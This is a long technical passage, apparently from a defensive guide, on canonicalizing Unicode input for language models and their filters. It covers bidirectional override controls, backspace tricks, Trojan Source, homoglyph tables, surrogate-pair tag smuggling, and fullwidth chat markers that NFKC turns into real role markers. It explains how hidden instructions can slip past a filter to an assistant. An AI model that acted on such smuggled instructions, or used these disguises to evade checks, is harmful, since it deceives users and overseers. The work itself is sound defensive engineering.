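The disagreements matter for a small table that leaves ASCII alone. Suppose a developer copies the file's entries for styled characters into such a table and runs it before NFKC. The table leaves "pay 100" unchanged but turns "pay 𝟏𝟎𝟎" into "pay lOO". NFKC alone would have merged the two strings, so the table gives an attacker a new disguise. Running NFKC first turns both into "pay 100" and leaves the copied entries with nothing to match. A developer who wants to avoid NFKC's other effects can get the same result by mapping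 𝟏 to 1 and 𝟎 to 0 in the table.

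## Resolving text direction and deletion controls

The steps in the last two sections delete or replace characters but never move them, so they can't undo a reordering. They also can't remove a letter that a backspace hides on screen.

### How software works out the display order

Numbers and English words still run from left to right inside Hebrew or Arabic text. A line that mixes directions has several plausible layouts, and the same text could have different meanings in two programs that lay it out differently. The Bidirectional Algorithm determines which layout to use, and the Unicode Consortium (2026) published the current version in September.

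The algorithm first classifies each character. Letters are "strong", which means they have their own direction. Most digits are "weak", and spaces and most punctuation marks are "neutral", so their direction depends on the characters around them. Each character then gets a level, which is even for left-to-right text and odd for right-to-left text. Finally, the software works down from the highest level to level 1, and at each level it reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or higher.

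The Consortium's examples use capitals to stand for Hebrew or Arabic letters. In the stored text "car means CAR.", the last word has level 1 and everything else has level 0. The screen shows "car means RAC.", and a Hebrew reader reads the last word from right to left as CAR. A number inside Hebrew text gets level 2. The software reverses it once on its own and once more along with the Hebrew around it, so the digits end up in their original order.

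The automatic rules go wrong most often where left-to-right and right-to-left text meet. If an English sentence quotes the Hebrew words "I NEED WATER!", the exclamation mark takes the direction of the English text and appears at the wrong end of the quotation. Writers can correct such cases with Unicode's twelve direction controls.

| Group | Code points | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | Act like an invisible letter with a direction |
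| Embeddings | U+202A, U+202B | Set the main direction of the text that follows |
| Overrides | U+202D, U+202E | Force every following character into one direction |
| Isolates | U+2066, U+2067, U+2068 | Set a direction and separate the text from its surroundings |
| Terminators | U+202C, U+2069 | End an embedding or override (the first) or an isolate (the second) |

Adding a right-to-left mark (U+200F) after an exclamation mark that follows Hebrew text puts the exclamation mark between two right-to-left characters, so it moves to the Hebrew side. Embeddings are riskier because their effects can spill over into nearby text, as W3C's *How to use Unicode controls for bidi text* warns. In one W3C example, an embedded book title pulls the price that follows it to the other side of the title. Unicode 6.3 introduced isolates to prevent this.

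### Why deleting the controls fails

In the account-number attack described earlier, the stored text is "account ", then U+202E, then "4321". The override makes the algorithm treat the digits as right-to-left letters at level 1, so the software reverses them once and the screen shows "account 1234". A right-to-left embedding would not have worked, because the digits would still count as a number and get level 2. The software would then reverse them twice, and they would appear as 4321.

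A canonicalizer that only deletes U+202E turns "account [U+202E]4321", which displays as "account 1234", into "account 4321". The ordinary text "account 1234" stays unchanged, so two strings that look the same have different canonical forms and the guarantee fails. Boucher and colleagues published a way of nesting controls that gives $2^{n-1}$ stored orders for a string of $n$ characters, all with the same display. A four-digit account number therefore has eight stored versions, and deleting the controls leaves eight different numbers.

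Deletion guarantees the same answer for all strings with the same visible characters in the same stored order. It therefore merges the disguised 4321 with a plain 4321, even though no reader would mistake one for the other.

To recover what the reader saw, the program has to resolve the text direction with the Bidirectional Algorithm and write the characters out in display order before it deletes the controls. Both strings then become "account 1234".

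The program also has to guess how the reader's screen laid out the text. The same string can look different in a left-to-right and a right-to-left paragraph, and the paragraph's direction may come from a web page or an app setting that the program can't access.

Line breaks also affect what the reader sees, because the software reverses each line separately. If U+202E comes before the stored text "dlrow olleh", a wide screen shows "hello world". If a narrow screen breaks the line between the two words, the first line reads "world" and the second "hello". This makes long reversed passages unreliable for an attacker, but a short account number usually fits on one line.

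### bidiSkeleton step by step

Unicode's bidiSkeleton function resolves the direction before it computes a skeleton. Besides the string, it takes a paragraph direction, which can be left-to-right, right-to-left, or the direction of the first strong character. The function has four steps:

1. Put the characters in display order.
2. Move each combining mark back behind its letter, since the reversal leaves marks in front of right-to-left letters.
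3. Replace characters that appear mirrored in right-to-left text. For example, a stored `>` looks like `<` there.
4. Apply internalSkeleton, the function from the previous section.

The Unicode Consortium illustrates this with two strings that mix Latin or Greek with Hebrew. Both contain the Hebrew letter shin with a dot, but the dot is a sin dot in one and a holam in the other. The table shows the calculation for a left-to-right paragraph.

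| Step | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| Stored order | Latin A, 1, `<`, shin, sin dot | Greek Alpha, shin, holam, `>`, 1 |
| Levels | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 1. Display order | Latin A, 1, `<`, sin dot, shin | Greek Alpha, 1, `>`, holam, shin |
| 2. Move marks | Latin A, 1, `<`, shin, sin dot | Greek Alpha, 1, `>`, shin, holam |
| 3. Mirror | No change | Greek Alpha, 1, `<`, shin, holam |
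| 4. internalSkeleton | Latin A, l, `<`, shin, dot above | Latin A, l, `<`, shin, dot above |

Most of the difference in levels comes from the digit. In the first string, it follows a Latin letter and takes that letter's direction. In the second, it follows a Hebrew letter, so it counts as a number inside Hebrew text and gets level 2. The `>` between the Hebrew letter and the number also becomes right-to-left. The final results match, so the strings are confusable in a left-to-right paragraph.

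In a right-to-left paragraph, the two strings look different. From left to right, the screen shows the first as shin, `>`, A, 1, with "A1" kept together as left-to-right text. It shows the second as 1, `<`, shin, Alpha, with the digit and the Alpha at opposite ends.

Neither string contains a direction control, so the resemblance comes entirely from the normal rules for Hebrew. A filter that checks only for these controls would miss it.

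The Consortium also describes a shortcut for left-to-right paragraphs, which lets a program skip the reordering if the string has no strong right-to-left characters. Taken literally, the shortcut fails on the account number, which contains only English letters, a space, digits and the override U+202E. An override does not count as a strong character, so the program would skip the reordering, delete the control and end up with 4321. The shortcut is meant for identifiers, which normally can't contain such controls. A canonicalizer for free text should use it only if the string also has no direction controls or Arabic-Indic digits, since two numbers written with those digits can swap places without any letters nearby.

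### Why display order is wrong for Arabic and Hebrew

The first three steps of bidiSkeleton would work as a canonicalizer for English, but they spell every Arabic or Hebrew word backwards. They list characters from left to right as they appear on screen, whereas Unicode stores Arabic and Hebrew in reading order, which is also the order language models learn from.

Rewriting text in display order can even produce a different message. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives an Arabic phrase meaning "forbidden father" that looks like "welcome" when software forces its letters to run from left to right. A canonicalizer that rewrote the phrase in display order would give the model almost exactly the letters of "welcome", with a stray space in the middle.

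Removing a legitimate control can change what a sentence appears to say. Another of the Consortium's examples is an Arabic sentence meaning "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", with both company names in Latin letters and an embedding around the whole sentence. Without the embedding, a left-to-right paragraph shows YouTube on the left and Google on the right. An Arabic reader starts from the right and reads that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

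That sentence is stored in reading order with or without the controls. A program can therefore delete them from the copy it sends to a model, but it should keep them in the copy it shows to a human moderator. For the reversed account number, deletion gives the model the digits in reverse order. The right treatment depends on whether a control helps display text that is already in reading order or disguises text that isn't, and a program can't tell which from the controls alone.

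A program could try to convert the display back into reading order, but several stored strings can share one display, as the confusable pair above nearly does. Always picking the same string for a given display would preserve the guarantee, but it would change some legitimate text from what its author typed.

A simpler approach treats the two situations separately. If a text has no right-to-left characters apart from the controls, the program resolves it to display order, which is also reading order for English. Otherwise, the program keeps the stored order, deletes the marks, embeddings and isolates, and rejects any overrides. An attacker could switch the program to the second rule by adding a Hebrew letter, but a reader would see the letter. Under the second rule, the program does not guarantee that texts that display identically get the same answer.

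### Resolving, rejecting or allowing isolates

The Consortium advises writers to avoid overrides wherever possible for security reasons, though it mentions part numbers as a legitimate use. Rejecting overrides should therefore affect very few honest messages. Rejecting all twelve controls would do much more harm, because Arabic and Hebrew writers need some of them for correct punctuation.

Another policy allows isolates as long as each one has a matching terminator. This limits the damage because text inside an isolate can't reorder text outside it, but an attacker can still reorder the text inside. In slides for their work on source code, Boucher and Anderson nest properly closed controls so that the stored text "abc def" appears as "def abc". Even a single right-to-left isolate can be enough. If it contains only "100 200", the screen shows "200 100".

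| Treatment | Result for the disguised 4321 | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the controls | 4321 | Same answer for the same stored order | Misses reorderings |
| Resolve, then delete | 1234 | Same answer for the same display, if the assumed layout is right | Scrambles Arabic and Hebrew |
| Reject all controls | No answer | No control can cause a wrong answer | Refuses some honest text |
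| Allow only balanced isolates | No answer | Text outside an isolate keeps its order | Text inside can still change places |

A policy that permits some isolates also has to delete them before the text reaches the model. Otherwise the plain text and a copy with a harmless isolate around one word would be different inputs. Deletion is safe for ordinary English inside a left-to-right isolate, because the isolate doesn't reorder the text, but it is unsafe for "100 200" inside a right-to-left isolate, which displays the two numbers in reverse order.

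Unicode's security profile for email addresses allows the three directional marks in the quoted name before an address but forbids the other nine controls, which could reorder text outside the quotation marks. The directional marks can still change the order in which text is displayed. If a right-to-left mark comes between "pay " and "100 200", a left-to-right paragraph shows "pay 200 100". A system that handles payment instructions in English would do better to resolve the text or reject all twelve controls.

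### Backspace, delete and carriage return

Deletion controls present the same choice. Deleting only the control turns p, x, backspace, a, y into "pxay". To recover "pay", the program has to simulate the backspace.

The canonicalizer can resolve backspaces in one pass. It copies each ordinary character to the output, and at each backspace (U+0008) it removes the last character from the output. In the attack from *Bad Characters*, each inserted character and its backspace cancel out, so the original string and all of its disguised versions get the same canonical form.

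A carriage return (U+000D) needs a different simulation, because it moves the cursor back to the start of the line, where new text overwrites the old. Boucher and colleagues give the example of "Hello ", a carriage return and "Goodbye World", which appears as "Goodbye World". The overwriting stops where the new text ends, so a program that deleted everything before the carriage return would sometimes be wrong. If "Goodbye World" comes first and "Hello" second, only the first five letters change and the screen shows "Helloye World".

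Deletion attacks depend more on the platform than Boucher suggests. On a typical terminal, a backspace moves the cursor one place to the left without erasing anything. The x in the example disappears because the a overwrites it, but an x followed by a backspace at the end of a word would remain visible. Many browsers and text editors don't carry out the backspace, so readers see "pxay". If a letter and its accent are separate code points, a backspace may remove both or only the accent, depending on the program.

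Carriage returns also appear in many ordinary text files. Windows ends each line with a carriage return followed by a line feed, and some older files use the carriage return alone. A canonicalizer should convert the Windows pair to a single line break before it checks for suspicious controls.

Because of these differences, a simulation can reproduce only one kind of display. It guarantees the same answer for strings that look the same on that display, but it may remove a letter that a reader on another platform saw. Rejecting backspaces, delete characters and stray carriage returns avoids having to guess which display the reader used. Boucher and colleagues suspect that few models have a legitimate use for deletion characters in their input, so rejection should rarely affect honest users. A system that has to accept old files can make an exception for the carriage return and treat it as a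 line break.

How a text is delivered also matters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested delivery over SMS and its successor, RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS. The paper tested no other kinds of imperceptible attack, so a developer who wants to know whether backspaces or overrides survive a particular messaging service has to send some through it and inspect the code points that arrive.

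### Trojan Source

Direction controls attracted the most attention as a way to hide malicious code. In *Trojan Source* (2021), Boucher and Anderson described programs whose parts appear on screen in a different order from the one processed by the compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. Open-source projects rely on people to review new code, and these reviewers would approve a program that doesn't do what it appears to do.

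Many programming languages accept any character inside comments, which the compiler ignores, and inside quoted strings. The attacker puts direction controls there and leaves them open, so their effect runs past the end of the comment. For example, a line can look like a comment followed by a check that the user is an administrator. In the stored file, the check is part of the comment, so the compiler skips it and everyone gets administrator access.

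The attack worked in twelve languages, including C, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Boucher's thesis describes a 99-day period in which the two researchers warned the affected organizations before publishing. Dozens of compilers, editors and code repositories received patches.

The reversed account number example does not apply to a language model that reviews code, because the compiler processes the stored order. Resolving the display order would give the model the same false version that fooled the human reviewer. A canonicalizer for code review should keep the stored order and flag the controls for a person to inspect. It also needs a rule for deletion controls, because *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of GPT models reading source code, includes both U+202E and the backspace among its attacks.

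In *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, Boucher and Anderson (2023) recommend that programming languages forbid unterminated direction controls in comments and strings, and that editors make the controls visible. The ban stops the original trick, which depends on a control affecting text past the end of a comment, but it does not cover every problem that Unicode's experts found later.

In January 2022, Davis, Leroy and colleagues (2022) proposed a Unicode working group in *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing*. In a revised proposal, the Unicode Consortium noted that the controls had been documented since the first version of Unicode in 1991. The group's first results were additions to existing standards in September 2022, according to the Unicode Consortium (2023). Its final product was a new standard, *Unicode Source Code Handling*.

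That standard includes a line of Rust that appears to shift a number right by eight bits, which divides it by 256. The stored operator is `<<`, which shifts left and multiplies by 256, but the right-to-left marks around it make it display as `>>`. These marks have no terminator, so a ban on unterminated controls would let this line through.

An example in the programming language Ada misleads readers without using any direction controls. A loop appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from its first letter, alef, to its last, tav. The stored range actually runs from tav to alef, which Ada treats as empty, so the loop never executes. The Consortium concludes from such cases that forbidding direction controls is not the solution.

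Under the standard, editors change the display to match the stored order. An editor divides each line into units such as names, operators and strings, and arranges the units in one fixed direction. It applies the Bidirectional Algorithm only inside each unit, so a Hebrew name stays readable without moving the code around it. Microsoft's Visual Studio does this, and Visual Studio Code has done so since version 1.66, although both always lay out comments from left to right.

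This protects only people who use such an editor, and programmers often read code in emails and terminals that can't recognize its structure. The standard therefore also describes a conversion to plain text, which removes unnecessary direction controls and inserts marks where the code needs them to display correctly. This is a form of canonicalization that standardizes the controls without changing the order of the code. It works only if programming languages ignore the inserted marks, and tool developers have been slow to adopt it. Rust's compiler already guards against the original attack, but its standard code formatter lacked the conversion as of June 2025, when Manishearth's request for it, *Implement the "conversion to plain text" algorithm from DUTS #55*, was still open.

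## The order of the steps and their place in the system

A canonicalizer can break the guarantee even if each step works correctly, because a later step can create a character that an earlier step was meant to remove. Suppose a program first replaces Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters, then removes accents by splitting each accented letter with NFKD and deleting the marks. The name "Zoë" can end in a Latin ë (U+00EB) or a Cyrillic ё (U+0451), which look the same.

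| Step | Latin "Zoë" | Disguised "Zoё" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 005A 006F 00EB | 005A 006F 0451 |
| 1. Replace look-alikes | No change | No change, if the table lists only the plain Cyrillic е |
| 2. Split letters, delete marks | 005A 006F 0065 | 005A 006F 0435 |

The second step leaves behind a Cyrillic е (U+0435), but the first step, which would have replaced it, has already run. Swapping the two steps turns both names into "Zoe".

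The AI-text detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* uses the order in the table. The paper calls its pipeline idempotent, meaning a second run changes nothing. This is true only if the look-alike table also lists accented letters such as the Chuvash ӑ (U+04D1), which splits into a Cyrillic а and a breve.

Several other pairs of steps have the same problem. The last three rows come from comments in the source code of *disarm*, whose developers had to work out a safe order for each pair.

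| Unsafe order | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apply NFC, then delete invisible characters | "café" with a zero-width joiner between the e and a separate accent | The e and the accent stay separate, unlike in a plain "café" |
| Allow two marks per letter, then delete control characters | Two accents, a null character, one more accent | Three accents in a row |
| Collapse repeated spaces, then delete invisible characters | Space, soft hyphen, space | Two spaces |
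| Replace curly punctuation, then spell out emoji | The emoji 👒 | The name "woman’s hat", with a new curly apostrophe |

For a canonicalizer that combines the steps of the last three sections, a safe order is:

1. Make sure the text is valid Unicode.
2. Resolve or reject direction controls and deletion controls.
3. Delete invisible characters.
4. Split characters with NFKD, or with NFD if the system has to keep text such as "10⁵".
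5. Replace look-alikes.
6. Join letters and accents with NFC.

The last step is necessary because a replacement can create a pair of characters that NFC would join. For example, Unicode has no single character for a Cyrillic а with an acute accent, but once the а is replaced with a Latin a, NFC would join the letter and accent into á. Project Navi handles this by running NFKC again after its homoglyph step.

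### Idempotence and the Spotify takeover

A canonicalizer $c$ is idempotent if $c(c(x)) = c(x)$ for every string $x$. The invariance theorem does not assume this, since it applies $c$ only once. But when $c(x)$ looks the same as $x$, as it should when $x$ is a disguise, the guarantee requires both strings to have the same canonical form, so $c(c(x))$ must equal $c(x)$. If a second run changes the result in such a case, the guarantee has failed. Idempotence alone does not ensure the guarantee, because a function that returns every string unchanged is idempotent but leaves look-alike strings distinct.

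Idempotence also matters because large systems often canonicalize the same text more than once. In 2013 Spotify described an attack from some years earlier that relied on this repetition. To take over the account "bigbird", an attacker registered the name "ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ", in small raised capitals. Spotify's canonicalizer turned it into "BIGBIRD", which nobody had taken, so the registration went through.

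The attacker then requested a password reset. Spotify's software canonicalized the new name to "BIGBIRD", looked up the email address for that name, and sent the reset link to the attacker. When the attacker used the link, the software canonicalized "BIGBIRD" again, got "bigbird", and set the new password on the victim's account.

The canonicalizer converted capitals to lower case before it applied NFKC. The raised letters have no lower-case forms, so the first step left them unchanged, and NFKC then turned them into ordinary capitals. The standard the code was based on avoided this with special tables, but only for characters in Unicode 3.2, and the raised letters are newer. Python 2.4 raised an error for such characters but Python 2.5 did not, so a routine upgrade introduced the vulnerability.

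Spotify's first fix was to accept only new names that were already in canonical form. Its permanent fix runs the old function on the name, runs it again on the output, and rejects the name if the two results differ. Rejection works for user names because the user can choose another, but a mail filter can't make strangers rewrite their messages.

### Repeating the steps until nothing changes

A program can instead repeat the whole sequence until a pass leaves the text unchanged. *PRECIS Framework* (Saint-Andre and Blanchet, 2017), an internet standard for preparing user names and similar strings, recommends this because its fixed order of rules is "not necessarily an idempotent procedure". If the text is still changing after three extra passes, the program should reject it.

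*Applying the rules three times to get a stable output string?* (Fisher, 2017) lists characters that need another pass under the standard's rules for nicknames. The letter ℌ (U+210C) becomes a capital H and the rupee sign ₨ (U+20A8) becomes "Rs", both after the lower-casing step. The free-standing diaeresis ¨ (U+00A8) becomes a space and a combining mark after the step that tidies spaces.

A developer in the mailing-list thread *I-D Action* doubted that any fixed number of passes would always be enough, because Unicode keeps adding characters. The Go version of the rules left programmers to repeat them themselves, and the developer expected many to miss the warning and apply the rules only once. A message in *Enforcement as an Idempotent operation* suggested adding a final mapping step to the standard instead.

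Repetition stops only if the steps can't keep undoing each other. One way to prove this is to give every code point a positive whole number as a weight $w$, chosen so that each replacement weighs less than the original:

$$w(a) > w(b_1) + \dots + w(b_k) \quad \text{whenever a step replaces } a \text{ with } b_1 \dots b_k$$

A deletion is the case $k = 0$. For instance, if f and i each weigh 1, the single character ﬁ can weigh 3. Every change then lowers the total weight of the text, which can't fall below zero, so the changes must end. NFD can split off an accent that NFC rejoins, so the total should be the weight of the text after NFD. Suitable weights exist as long as no chain of replacements leads from a character back to itself.

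A table that maps capital I to l and l to capital I would swap the two letters forever if applied repeatedly. Escaping text for a web page doesn't reach a stable result either. It turns `&` into `&amp;`, and a second pass produces `&amp;amp;`, so escaping should not be one of the repeated steps.

Repeating the steps until the text stops changing may still leave look-alike strings different. The badly ordered table in the homoglyph section turned "pay 𝟏𝟎𝟎" into "pay lOO" and left "pay 100" unchanged. Both results are stable, so more passes won't make them match.

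### Tag characters that re-form

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a deletion step that can recreate the character it deletes. Java stores the tag character U+E0001 as the surrogate pair DB40 DC01. An attacker can send the four units DB40 DB40 DC01 DC01, in which only the middle two form a pair. A Java function often recommended online deletes that pair, and the outer two units then join to form a new U+E0001.

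AWS's replacement repeats the deletion until nothing changes and also removes unpaired surrogates. Removing them makes the repetition unnecessary, because once every unpaired surrogate is gone, the text consists of complete characters, and deleting some of them can't create a new one. Repetition alone would be slow. With 5,000 copies of DB40 followed by 5,000 of DC01, each pass would find only one pair to delete, so the program would need 5,000 passes.

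Python strings hold whole code points, so AWS's Python version needs only one pass. Valid UTF-8 can't contain unpaired surrogates, but JSON escape codes can still introduce them, so the check for valid Unicode belongs at the start.

### Text that becomes markup

Canonicalization can also turn harmless text into something dangerous for the next program. NFKC changes the fullwidth `＜script＞` into `<script>`, as the *disarm* documentation warns. If a website removes script tags before canonicalizing, it creates the tag it meant to block.

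File paths have a similar weakness. A look-alike table may map the fraction slash ⁄ (U+2044) to an ordinary slash, and NFKC turns the two-dot leader ‥ (U+2025) into two full stops. The string `‥⁄secret` then becomes `../secret`, which many systems interpret as a file in the parent folder.

To guard against this, version 0.10.0 of disarm ended two pipelines by replacing slashes with underscores and shortening runs of full stops. That is sensible for file names, but it turns "and/or" into "and_or" and breaks web addresses, so a canonicalizer for a language model should leave these characters alone. The program that uses the text has to make it safe for that use. For example, a web page should write `<` as `&lt;` just before displaying it.

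Chatbots have a version of this problem because chat software joins the messages of a conversation into one string, with special marker strings that show who wrote each part. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Delta Tokenizer*, explain that the tokenizer recognizes these markers before it normalizes the text. If an attacker writes a marker with fullwidth punctuation, the tokenizer treats it as ordinary text. But if NFKC runs before the tokenizer, it turns the imitation into a real marker, and the words after it may appear to come from the system's operator. To prevent this, the software can canonicalize and tokenize each message separately, with marker recognition turned off, and then add the real markers as token IDs.

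Any safety check on text therefore has to run on its final form. This includes length limits, because NFKC expands the single Arabic character ﷺ (U+FDFA) to 18 code points.

### The same text for every component

The theorem covers only programs that receive $c(x)$. If an email assistant has a filter in front of it, canonicalizing the text for only one of them can be worse than not canonicalizing it at all.

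| Filter receives | Assistant receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical text | Original text | The filter never receives a hidden instruction that the assistant does |
| Original text | Canonical text | The filter misses a disguised word that the assistant receives in plain form |
| Canonical text | Canonical text | Either program can still be wrong, but disguises make no difference |

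In the first row, the canonicalizer removes the evidence before the message reaches the filter. The filter might have flagged an instruction in tag characters if it had received the original, but it now receives a clean message and approves it.

The assistant's tools also need the canonical text, since in the experiments by Graves a code tool let most models decode hidden instructions. A coding tool that edits a file is an exception because it has to find the exact original characters. It can keep the original text and a record of each canonical character's position in it, without passing the original to the model.

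*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends comparing the raw and canonical versions of an input and ensuring that the tokenizers of the safety filter and the main model handle Unicode the same way. The result of the comparison should go to a log or a human reviewer, not to the model.

### Normalization inside tokenizers

Zhang and Cao examined eleven tokenizers from current open models and found that most do no normalization, though many developers might expect them to handle canonicalization.

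| Built-in normalization | Tokenizers |
|---|---|
| NFC | Qwen3, Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M3 |
| An empty list of steps | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| None | Llama 3.1, gpt-oss, GLM-5.2, OLMo 3, Ministral 3, Nemotron 3 |

None of the eleven tokenizers normalizes with NFKC, and NFC doesn't remove zero-width spaces or Cyrillic look-alikes. BERT's tokenizer already deleted invisible characters in 2018. *TokSuite* (2025) points out that without any normalization, a vocabulary can contain two tokens that both look like "é".

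Whether text is normalized also depends on the software that runs the model. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's tokenizer applies NFC when a model's settings specify it, while llama.cpp and ollama, two popular programs for running models, ignore the setting. The same Korean sentence can therefore reach the same model as different tokens.

Differences in normalization can also affect systems that combine two models. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text quickly and a larger one checks it. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) notes that if the two models' tokenizers normalize differently, the larger model may not receive the text the small one drafted.

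A canonicalizer that ends with NFC avoids most of these differences. A tokenizer that applies NFC or no normalization leaves the canonicalizer's output unchanged, provided that the tokenizer and canonicalizer follow the same version of Unicode. The canonicalizer has to run before the tokenizer, in code that the developer controls.

### Text that arrives later

The user's message is often only a small part of what a model receives. An assistant may also read search results, documents and the output of other programs, and an attacker can put disguised text in any of these. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through web pages, covers look-alike characters as well as text that a page's code hides or moves off the screen. Canonicalization deals only with the characters. The program that processes the page's code has to remove the hidden passages separately, and doing so can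 also remove useful content.

Retrieved text should go through the canonicalizer after the last decoding step. A web page can encode a zero-width space as `&#8203;`, which contains only ordinary ASCII characters. A canonicalizer that runs on the page's source does not change it, and the browser or parser then turns it into U+200B. Web addresses can encode the same character as `%E2%80%8B`.

Attackers can also nest encodings. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), on attacks against AI agents that make payments, tested an input scanner that caught look-alikes, zero-width characters and fullwidth letters but missed instructions in Base64 and URL encoding. The paper proposes decoding the input repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the text at every level, but it does not implement this or test nested encodings.

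Such a loop stops if every decoding step shortens the text, as these do, but it can decode too much. In a lesson on web design, `&lt;b&gt;` is an example for the reader, and decoding it would turn it into a formatting command. The canonicalizer should therefore undo only the encodings that the rest of the system will undo. Project Navi's library includes a decoder for nested encodings but leaves it off by default, which is reasonable. The library can also clean every string inside a nested data structure, which is useful for tool results.

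If a message arrives in pieces, the program has to wait for all of it before canonicalizing, because NFC can join characters where two pieces meet. Text saved before the canonicalizer was installed, such as stored web pages, can also bypass the defense, so the system has to canonicalize it before a model uses it.

### Testing an implementation

The earlier test for deletions, which runs every valid code point through a library, can also check replacements. If $h(a) = h(b)$, where $h(a)$ is the canonicalizer's output for the code point $a$, swapping $a$ for $b$ has no effect. If the code treats each code point separately, comparing all the results with the intended lists proves that the code implements them.

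The test also finds characters that the canonicalizer changes by mistake. AWS's corrected Java function checks for surrogates after cutting each code point to 16 bits. This turns U+1D800, a symbol for writing sign language, into the surrogate D800, so the function deletes it. The function deletes some rare Chinese characters for the same reason, and an exhaustive test would report all of these deletions.

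The documentation of disarm 0.12.0 lists exhaustive tests of the 63,488 valid code points up to U+FFFF, along with every Korean syllable and several other groups. Tag characters and mathematical letters lie above U+FFFF, so they need separate tests.

Checking code points one at a time can't find faults that depend on combinations, such as the "café" example. Testing all pairs would take more than a trillion runs. Property-based testing instead generates random strings and checks a general rule on each. For version 0.10.0, disarm's developers mixed random characters with 28 that attackers often use, including direction controls, Cyrillic letters and combining accents. They ran 1,000 strings of up to 39 characters through each test to check that a second pass changed nothing and that no direction control remained.

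Those idempotence tests applied NFC to both results before comparing them, which hid any difference between é and an e with a separate accent. A tokenizer without NFC treats the two forms differently. One of the pipelines in that version also ran NFKC before deleting zero-width characters, which is the unsafe order in the "café" example. The tests could not have caught the result. Version 0.12.0 lists the deletions before the final normalization and has two more NFC steps. Tests for a model's input should compare the results code point by code point.

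A more direct test makes one permitted change to a random string and checks that both versions have the same canonical form. Testing one change at a time is enough in principle, by the earlier argument about steps on a graph, but the test covers only the strings that the program generates.

A machine-checked proof can cover every string. In a language such as Lean, a developer writes the canonicalizer and a proof that it merges all permitted changes, and a small program checks each step of the proof. The proof applies to the real system only if that system runs the same code with the same tables. The disarm documentation describes its assurance as "machine-verifiable", but the methods it lists are build-time checks, exhaustive tests and randomized tests.

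Developers can check the normalization steps using the Unicode standard's information on conformance testing. The tests are worth running even on a well-known library, because fast normalizers take shortcuts. Version 16.0 of the standard added a section on contexts where these shortcuts need care, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UAX #15, Unicode Normalization Forms*.

### Pinning the Unicode version

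All of these tests apply to one version of Unicode, but mismatches are rare in ordinary text. Zhang and Cao ran 3.8 billion web documents through a fast tokenizer program and compared its output with the standard program's for each of the eleven tokenizers. Only 558 of the 41.8 billion results differed, about one in 75 million. They had saved 554 of those cases, each caused by a rare character that the fast program handled according to a newer version of Unicode. After they gave both programs the same Unicode data, all the results matched.

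A test on a few million ordinary documents would probably have missed the problem because the characters involved are rare. But an attacker who knows which versions two components use can look up the characters they handle differently and put one in a message.

A developer should therefore choose one version of Unicode for the canonicalizer, the filter and the tokenizer, and ship the data with the software instead of relying on the programming language's copy. The system can reject characters that this version doesn't include or replace them with �, which would have stopped the Spotify attack. It then won't accept new emoji until its next update. An update can add look-alikes to the tables and change existing results, so the developer has to repeat the tests and recompute any stored canonical text, such as the user names in a database.

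## Look-alikes that the tables do not cover

Exhaustive tests can prove that a canonicalizer implements its tables, but not that the tables are complete. For example, font designers draw the old Cyrillic letter ѹ (U+0479) as an o joined to a y. *"oy" is ѹ*, by paultendo, compared the curves in Helvetica's font file and found that the letter has the same outline as "oy". Unicode's confusables file had no entry for the letter when paultendo checked. A canonicalizer built on that file rewrites "employer" and "emplѹer" to different strings, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and the model's answers to them can differ.

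As Shill and Nandi's small table showed, one missed character can spoil a whole text. The developers of disarm tested their library on 1,314 characters from the confusables file that imitate a single Latin letter. It neutralized about 95% of them, but it gave an attacked text the same form as the clean one only 63% to 68% of the time. These figures are consistent, because a library that handles 95% of look-alikes would handle all of eight randomly chosen substitutions with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. An attacker who has read the table can instead choose characters that the library misses.

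### Why pairs are missing

The confusables file focuses on characters that can appear in names, and the Unicode Consortium says it has not prioritized scripts in limited use. This is reasonable for names, because a separate list recommends which characters to allow in them. That list excludes ѹ because the letter is obsolete, regardless of its resemblance to "oy". Spam filters and chatbots accept free text, which can contain characters outside that list.

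The file also has gaps among the characters that names may contain. Freytag (2022) compared the file with rules that panels of local experts had written for ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet domain names, and sent the Consortium a long list of missing entries in *Response to PRI 451*. The Myanmar letters nga (င) and wa (ဝ), for instance, look like c and o, so together they could imitate the ".co" at the end of a web address. The Consortium planned to revise the file significantly for version 18.0, so it may since have filled some of the gaps described here.

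New gaps appear because every version of Unicode adds characters. A system can reject characters newer than its data, but old characters can go unlisted for decades. After a report in September 2026, the Unicode Consortium decided to add nine groups of Chinese characters to the file in a future version. One group pairs 金 (U+91D1) with 釒 (U+91D2), the form it takes on the left side of other characters. Both have been in Unicode since the early 1990s. The Consortium also doesn't guarantee that existing entries will stay the same between versions.

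Some pairs look alike only in certain fonts. Whisper Security's *Whisper visual-confusables (v1.0)* (2026) compares pairs from the confusables file in the fonts that browsers use for their address bars on Android, Apple and Windows devices. It lists 2,402 pairs that look alike on at least one platform, of which 400 look alike on all three. A canonicalizer on a server can't detect which font the reader has. It can merge all 2,402 pairs and lose distinctions that many readers see, or merge only the 400 and miss the rest. On a web page, an attacker can also supply a font that draws any character as any other, which no table can cover.

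Other strings look alike only as a whole. The Tamil letters sha (U+0BB6) and sa (U+0BB8) are normally easy to tell apart. But the word "shri", a respectful title, can begin with either letter, followed by the same three code points, and some very common software draws the two spellings identically. Each entry in the confusables file starts from a single character, so the file could match ѹ to "oy", just as it maps œ to "oe", but it can't match one four-character sequence to another. Mapping sha to sa would merge the two letters in every other word, so the canonicalizer needs a separate rule for the whole sequence.

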